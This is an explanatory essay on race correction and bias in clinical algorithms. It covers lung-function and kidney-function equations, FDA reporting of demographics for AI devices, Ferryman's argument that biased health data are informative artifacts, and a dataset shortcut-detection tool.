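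Suppose a laboratory predicts 4.0 litres for two people of the same age, height and sex, but cuts the prediction by 15 percent, to 3.4 litres, for the one who is Black. A race-neutral equation might predict 3.7 litres for both. In the table, a result below 80 percent of the prediction counts as low, which is a traditional rule of thumb. The volumes are invented.

| Patient | Measured volume | With race correction | Race-neutral |
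|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.9 litres | 85 percent, normal | 78 percent, low |
| White | 3.1 litres | 78 percent, low | 84 percent, normal |

Both patients' results have changed even though their lungs have not. Ferryman pointed out that clinicians would have trouble interpreting earlier results and explaining the change to patients.

The main argument for dropping the correction is that it may make disease look normal. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* explains that the 2012 equations came from measurements in which healthy Black people had lower lung function on average. Using these equations as the standard assumes that this lower level is healthy, when it may partly reflect worse living conditions. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* mentions childhood pollution and nutrition as more plausible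 explanations than innate differences. The correction also seems to add little, since Non, Bailey and colleagues (2023) found in *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* that race-specific equations did no better at accounting for breathlessness or chest scan results.

The case for keeping the correction, or at least delaying its removal, depends on how people use the results. A low reading can lead to earlier treatment or disability benefits, but it can also affect a patient's chemotherapy dose, insurance premiums or chance of becoming a firefighter. Dropping the correction would therefore help some Black patients and harm others, and some White patients would lose a diagnosis.

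The ethics centre of the veterans' health system agreed that using race had "insufficient ethical justification" but found "considerable uncertainty about the consequences" of the new equation. The system paused the change after about 30 percent of its facilities had switched, its officials wrote in *Reply to: Letter to the Editor*. Sporn, Conner and colleagues, clinicians at one of its Chicago hospitals, disagreed with waiting in their letter *The Time for Race-Neutral Pulmonary Function Norms is Now* (2024).

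The American Thoracic Society has advised race-neutral lung-function equations since 2023. Ferryman and three co-authors published an article on the ethics of the question in 2022. The National Academies summary mentions the article and the advice together but doesn't show that one led to the other. The society's advice seems right for judging whether lungs are healthy. The uncertainty is mostly about the cut-offs for jobs, surgery and benefits. Institutions chose these when the old predictions were in use and should now review them.

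Obermeyer opposes the lung correction, but in an interview with the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, he gave an example of when an algorithm should consider race. A Black woman with no family history of breast cancer may have relatives who had the disease but were never diagnosed. A screening algorithm that doesn't include her race will give too much weight to her family history and underestimate her risk.

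### Missing demographic data in FDA records

Ferryman and her colleagues also examined the records of AI devices authorised by the FDA, whose draft framework she had criticised in 2020. In her slides, she reported that most did not include demographic information in their performance testing, but gave no numbers.

Other researchers have counted how often AI medical devices come with demographic data. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, read the public summaries for 692 devices authorised up to 2023. Only 25, or 3.6 percent, gave the patients' race or ethnicity, and 77.9 percent gave no demographic data at all. (Their discussion section says 14.5 percent reported race or ethnicity, which contradicts their results.) A newer count, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled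 Medical Devices*, found that 95.5 percent did not report demographic characteristics and 91.3 percent reported no assessment of bias. The two counts probably used different criteria, so they don't show that reporting got worse.

These figures measure public disclosure. A company may have given the FDA results by race that don't appear in the public summary, and a device with no published breakdown may work equally well for everyone. But a hospital choosing a device usually has only the public documents, and it can't tell from them whether the device works equally well across races.

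The FDA has since adopted the idea behind the framework Ferryman criticised. Companies can now seek advance authorisation for specified updates to their software, as *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* describes. The agency's principles of good machine learning practice, issued with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021, call for representative data but are not binding.

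Public oversight has also become less certain. The FDA's list of AI devices passed 1,000 in December 2024, then went six months without an update while the federal government moved to deregulate AI, according to STAT News' *As AI Device Market Grows, FDA's Accounting Goes Silent* (2025).

Hospitals have legal duties of their own under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which Ferryman listed on her governance slide. The section bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 regulation under it required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by the decision tools they use. But in November 2026 Runquist said federal requirements were being narrowed, and advised health systems to audit tools for equity before buying them and to include transparency requirements in their vendor contracts.

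## Biased data as evidence about society, 2023 to 2026

Ferryman's advice to find out why data are biased before repairing them comes from *Considering Biased Data as Informative Artifacts in AI-Assisted Health Care*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine on 31 August 2023. She wrote it with Maxine Mackintosh, of Genomics England and the Alan Turing Institute, and Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT computer scientist she had worked with in 2020. The three urged developers to treat biased clinical data as archaeologists treat what they dig up. A broken pot is still evidence of how people lived, and a gap in a hospital's records may similarly show which patients its doctors did not test.

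The usual response to biased data is a technical repair to the data or the model. *How an archaeological approach can help leverage biased data in AI* (Ouyang, 2023) reports that Ferryman and her two co-authors wanted to supplement such repairs with social and historical research, not replace them. Ferryman later told an audience of imaging specialists that "we shouldn't throw out the data that we have as garbage".

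AuntMinnie's *SIIM*, a radiology news report on that talk, lists the steps in each approach but doesn't pair them, so this table pairs them in the order listed.

| Problem | Technical approach | Artifact approach |
|---|---|---|
| Values adjusted by race | Adjust the model to approximate the differences in performance between groups | Ask why clinicians adjusted the values, whether the adjustment has changed and how they use it, then revise the model's question or assumptions |
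| Missing records | Collect more data, estimate the missing values, or remove groups likely to have gaps | Find out why the records are missing, and teach people about barriers to care |
| Undertreated or excluded groups | Obtain other data from more diverse sources | Study who receives less treatment, and build new tools if necessary |

An interdisciplinary group would do the work in the last column. Ghassemi told Ouyang that developers of clinical models should bring in a bioethicist or suitably trained clinician while they are still deciding what the model should predict.

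In *Health data as political artifacts*, an undated University of Oslo post, Ferryman goes further and argues against the word "bias" itself. Her example is that doctors more often find lung cancer at an advanced stage in Black patients, which she links to the lack of early screening. A dataset could include every group in the right proportion and still reflect this disparity. This is a good argument against relying on representative samples alone, but a weaker one against the word "bias", since developers still need a name for errors they can measure and the 2023 article kept "biased" in its title.

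### The kidney equation

The article's example of race-corrected data is the formula for kidney function. Laboratories measure creatinine, a muscle waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, and use it to estimate the filtration rate, which is roughly the percentage of normal function. An early formula from 1973 used data from only 249 White men, according to Undark's *Can an Equation to Help Determine Kidney Health Be Racist?*, and a 1999 successor drew on a more diverse group.

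Later equations gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function for the same blood test, on the blanket assumption that Black people have more muscle. The belief that their kidneys differ is much older. Howard, in *How Bias Persists*, traces it to Thomas Jefferson, who wrote in 1787, without evidence, that Black people "secrete less by the kidneys".

For a man whose creatinine S is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 version of the equation and its 2021 replacement are:

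2009: 141 × 0.993ᵃᵍᵉ ÷ (S ÷ 0.9)¹·²⁰⁹, multiplied by 1.159 if he is Black

2021: 142 × 0.9938ᵃᵍᵉ ÷ (S ÷ 0.9)¹·²⁰⁰

The multiplier matches an example that the kidney specialist Martha Pavlakis gave in Scientific American's *Removing Bias from Devices and Diagnostics Can Save Lives*. In her example, the laboratory report for a creatinine of 4.0 put kidney function at 19 percent, or 22 percent for an African American. The next table applies both equations to a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5.

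| Patient | 2009 equation | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| Not Black | 17.9 | 19.2 |

American patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20. Under the old equation, the Black man would have had to wait until his kidneys got worse. Pavlakis said that half the Black patients on the transplant list gained priority from the effort to correct this. The change also puts some other patients at a disadvantage. A 60-year-old White man whose estimate was 19 under the old equation has an estimate of 20.3 under the new one, which is too high to qualify.

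A developer might use records from before 2021 to predict which patients will need dialysis. If a technical check showed that the model underestimates the risk for Black patients, the developer could raise their scores until the error disappeared. A developer who knew the history would look for the race multiplier and recalculate every estimate from the creatinine results with the new equation. That repair is better because it removes the cause of the error and the finished model doesn't need patients' race as an input.

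Recalculating the estimates would not repair everything. If the model predicts which patients doctors will refer to a specialist, its labels come from decisions that doctors made with the old numbers. The developer would need a different label, such as later kidney failure. In *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that removing race from a model isn't enough when its data carry earlier corrections, or when other variables allow it to infer race.

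Kidney specialists investigated and replaced their own equation before the 2023 article appeared, so the case illustrates the artifact approach but doesn't test it. They also needed data as well as history. CMSS (2023), the council of American medical specialty societies, lists getting data to model alternatives among the obstacles to changing such formulas. A better formula also doesn't guarantee better care. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* describes "Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough", the first study of how the 2021 equation affected care decisions.

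### What the inquiry adds to a finished model

The strongest case for historical inquiry is missing data, because the records alone often can't show how to fill the gaps. If 60 of 100 patients had a test and 12 tested positive, a simple program would assume that the other 40 have the same rate of disease, 20 percent, and add 8 cases. This is reasonable if the 40 missed the test because a machine broke down. But 8 is too many if doctors tested only people they suspected of having the disease, and too few if the sickest patients couldn't get to the clinic. The records are identical in all three cases, so to find out which one happened, the developer has to ask the people who ordered the tests or the patients who missed them.

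Other steps in the artifact approach may leave the model unchanged. Teaching people about barriers to care could improve a clinic without changing the model's predictions. A team might also conclude that the hospital should fund patient transport instead of an algorithm. These can be good results, but a developer who wants a more accurate product has little reason to pay for them.

Knowing the history also isn't enough to decide whether a model should include race. Ouyang describes a study by Ghassemi, her student Vinith Suriyakumar and Berk Ustun, of the University of California at San Diego, which found that adding attributes such as self-reported race can worsen predictions for minority patients. An invented example shows one way this can happen. White patients are 80 percent of the total, and 20 percent of them have a disease. Black men and Black women are 10 percent each, and their rates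 are 30 and 20 percent respectively. A model with no information about individuals predicts 21 percent for everybody. Given race but not sex, it predicts 20 percent for White patients and 25 percent for Black patients. The estimate for Black men improves, but the one for Black women goes from 1 point too high to 5 points too high.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, argue that algorithms need data on race and ethnicity to counter bias, Kennedy reports in *Researchers Propose Framework to Ensure Equitable Healthcare Algorithms*. Ghassemi argued that there is no single right answer and "the solution needs to fit the evidence". That seems right, so a developer who has learned why a correction exists must still test the model with and without race, separately for each group.

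Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University supported the artifact approach in Ouyang's article. She expected a lung cancer dataset from a Ugandan hospital to have different biases from an American one, and thought that attention to local context would help developers serve particular populations. She also hoped it would lead to policies that remove the causes of bias. Nsoesie was not entirely independent, since MIT's *The downside of machine learning in health care* reports that she had already written a paper with Ghassemi about the risks of medical AI. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024), published in the same journal as the artifact paper, agreed that biased training data can reveal society's values and biases, but added that the data can also amplify them.

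In *Informative Artifacts in AI-Assisted Care*, a letter responding to the proposal, Azizi, Vedelli and Anand (2023) also warned that AI trained on data with little information about race and ethnicity was likely to amplify inequities. Research into the data won't protect patients if a hospital is already using the model.

No published study seems to have compared the two approaches. A fair comparison would give two teams the same records and budget, and one team would spend part of its budget finding out how the hospital produced the records. The researchers would then test both teams' models on new patients who had all had the same examination. Until someone does this, the case for the artifact approach rests on examples like the kidney equation.

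It is also unclear who would pay. Ouyang mentions a $130 million programme at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, but its purpose is to create new datasets. Sharing the results could reduce the cost. *The Data Artifacts Glossary* (Gameiro, Woite and colleagues, 2025) presents a community repository of biases in health datasets, so that one team's research could help everyone who uses the same data.

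### The keynote to imaging specialists

Ferryman took these ideas to the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, whose members run the computer systems that store and analyse medical scans. She opened its annual meeting in National Harbor, Maryland, on 27 June 2024 with a talk called "Thinking of Informatics as Social Infrastructure", according to the programme in Imaging Technology News (2024).

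Her main claim was that information technologies are "active participants in shaping social worlds" and can close off some possibilities and open others. The old kidney reports illustrate this well, though AuntMinnie does not attribute the example to the talk. When a laboratory printed one result for African Americans and another for everyone else, clinicians had to sort each patient by race to know which number applied.

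She said that people can also build values into such systems deliberately, and gave two sets of data principles as examples. The FAIR principles ask that data be findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other systems) and reusable. Ferryman connected them with fairness in the ordinary sense, saying that data should not be available only to "a privileged few". Indigenous communities developed the CARE principles of collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

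Ferryman noted that the FAIR and CARE data principles can conflict. If a clinic holds scans from members of an Indigenous nation, researchers following FAIR would want to make the scans easy to find and reuse, while under CARE the nation could refuse a project or set conditions. FAIR reduces the conflict by allowing restricted access if the conditions are clear, but a refusal would still leave a gap in the training data. A developer who filled that gap with estimates might improve the model while overriding the community's decision, which is another reason to ask why data are missing before replacing them.

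She also endorsed "health equity by design", which the federal office for health information technology had called for that April. Developers would consider equity when they plan a system, and not rely only on audits of the finished product. The spending algorithm from the Optum study shows the advantage of considering equity early, since its main fault was the choice of what to predict.

Ferryman said that research pointed to a future in which radiologists, informatics and AI shape one another, not one in which AI replaces people. She cited growing evidence that humans and AI work together at some tasks, and invited radiologists to reconsider what their job includes. But *Inequity in imaging*, a 2025 statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, cites studies of mammograms, lung nodules and chest X-rays in which incorrect AI output led radiologists to make incorrect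 decisions. If a model misses more disease in one group, a radiologist who trusts it may start to miss more in that group too.

Imaging specialists matter to regulators because most medical AI is in their field. By the end of 2025 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, three quarters of them in radiology, according to the newsletter *The doctor's blind spot*. The agency acknowledged in a 2021 action plan that it needed better ways to evaluate algorithmic bias. Ferryman suggested that the specialists could help by using a bias-detection tool from the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, following new recommendations on race and ethnicity in brain imaging research, and joining the Radiology Health Equity Coalition. All three steps are voluntary, and the first is part of the technical approach.

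### A tool that searches for shortcuts

Researchers at Johns Hopkins and the FDA have since built a tool that checks data before anyone trains a model. Ferryman was not involved. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues call it G-AUDIT in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025). ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported its publication in July 2026.

G-AUDIT looks for shortcuts, features that accompany a disease in the training data without being signs of it. Mathias Unberath, one of the tool's developers, gave the example of rulers in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. Cancer clinics often photograph a growth beside a ruler, so a model may learn to associate rulers with cancer and then do badly on a smartphone picture without one.

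The tool gives each attribute A two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Detectability measures how well a model can work out the attribute from the image or record. An attribute is a likely shortcut if both scores are high compared with other attributes. The researchers adjust the scores for chance and the number of categories. These are some of their results for 25,331 images of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign.

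| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image height probably identifies the camera or clinic. Its utility looks small, but the researchers estimated that a model relying on a shortcut this informative could lose up to about 0.2 from its AUC, the probability that it ranks a malignant image above a benign one.

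The zero for skin colour means that knowing a patient's skin colour gave almost no information about which lesions in the collection were malignant. It doesn't show that a model would work equally well on dark skin. A collection with only ten dark-skinned patients could get the same score, and a model trained on it could still fail on such patients. The researchers also excluded images with missing attributes, which is where the artifact approach would begin.

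Missing values turned up again in the records of 34,386 intensive care patients, where they made up a large share of the most detectable possible shortcuts. One was a missing temperature, which G-AUDIT can flag, but it can't show whether staff skipped the measurement because the patient was well, dying or neglected. Drenkow and colleagues say experts must still judge whether an attribute is a reasonable clue or a flaw.

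Local knowledge matters even more in their third test, on stigmatising language in medical notes. In two of three tasks, the clinical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. But about 95 percent of patients in paediatrics were Black and all patients in obstetrics and gynaecology were female, so specialty could partly stand in for both. An automatic audit could make Ferryman's approach take less work by narrowing down what people need to investigate, provided they also check for groups with too few records.

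### The Bioethics in the Margins interview

Ferryman returned to her argument in an hour-long interview on the podcast *Bioethics in the Margins*. WhichPodcast dates the episode to 25 May 2026. The hosts, Johnson and Barwise, summarise what she said in their notes but quote little of it. She traced her interest in technology to an early curiosity about how cultures define illness.

One of her examples was the sequencing of the human genome, from which scientific communities drew "strikingly different conclusions" about race and biology. The notes don't include those conclusions, but she may have meant the finding that any two people share about 99.9 percent of their DNA. Some scientists took this as proof that race has no genetic basis, while others began to look for medically important differences between groups in the remaining 0.1 percent, which is about three million of the genome's three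 billion letters. Both groups could accept the same measurement and disagree about which part of it mattered. The artifact approach faces the same difficulty, because an interdisciplinary group may agree on the data and still disagree about what they mean.

Ferryman also discussed generative AI and the pulse oximeter. Doctors had known for decades that oximeters made errors in people with darker skin before the COVID-19 pandemic drew attention to the problem. The FDA issued a safety warning in 2021, according to the Doris Duke Foundation's *When Bias Looks Like Precision*. In February 2025, Ferryman had co-written two articles on the devices in the medical journal JAMA, one on whether manufacturers followed the FDA's guidance to test oximeters on diverse people.

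Ferryman told the hosts that flawed technologies can reveal society's inequities, having made a similar point to Discover in 2022, when she said that unequal accuracy could point to unequal care. The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts explained in a National Academies publication that the oximeter's fault came from calibrating it on people with lighter skin. Manufacturers can use that explanation to decide what to change, but it is less help to a developer working with old records. The kidney estimates can be recalculated from the original blood test, but the oximeter's error varies from patient to patient, so the true oxygen level can't be recovered unless someone also took a blood sample.
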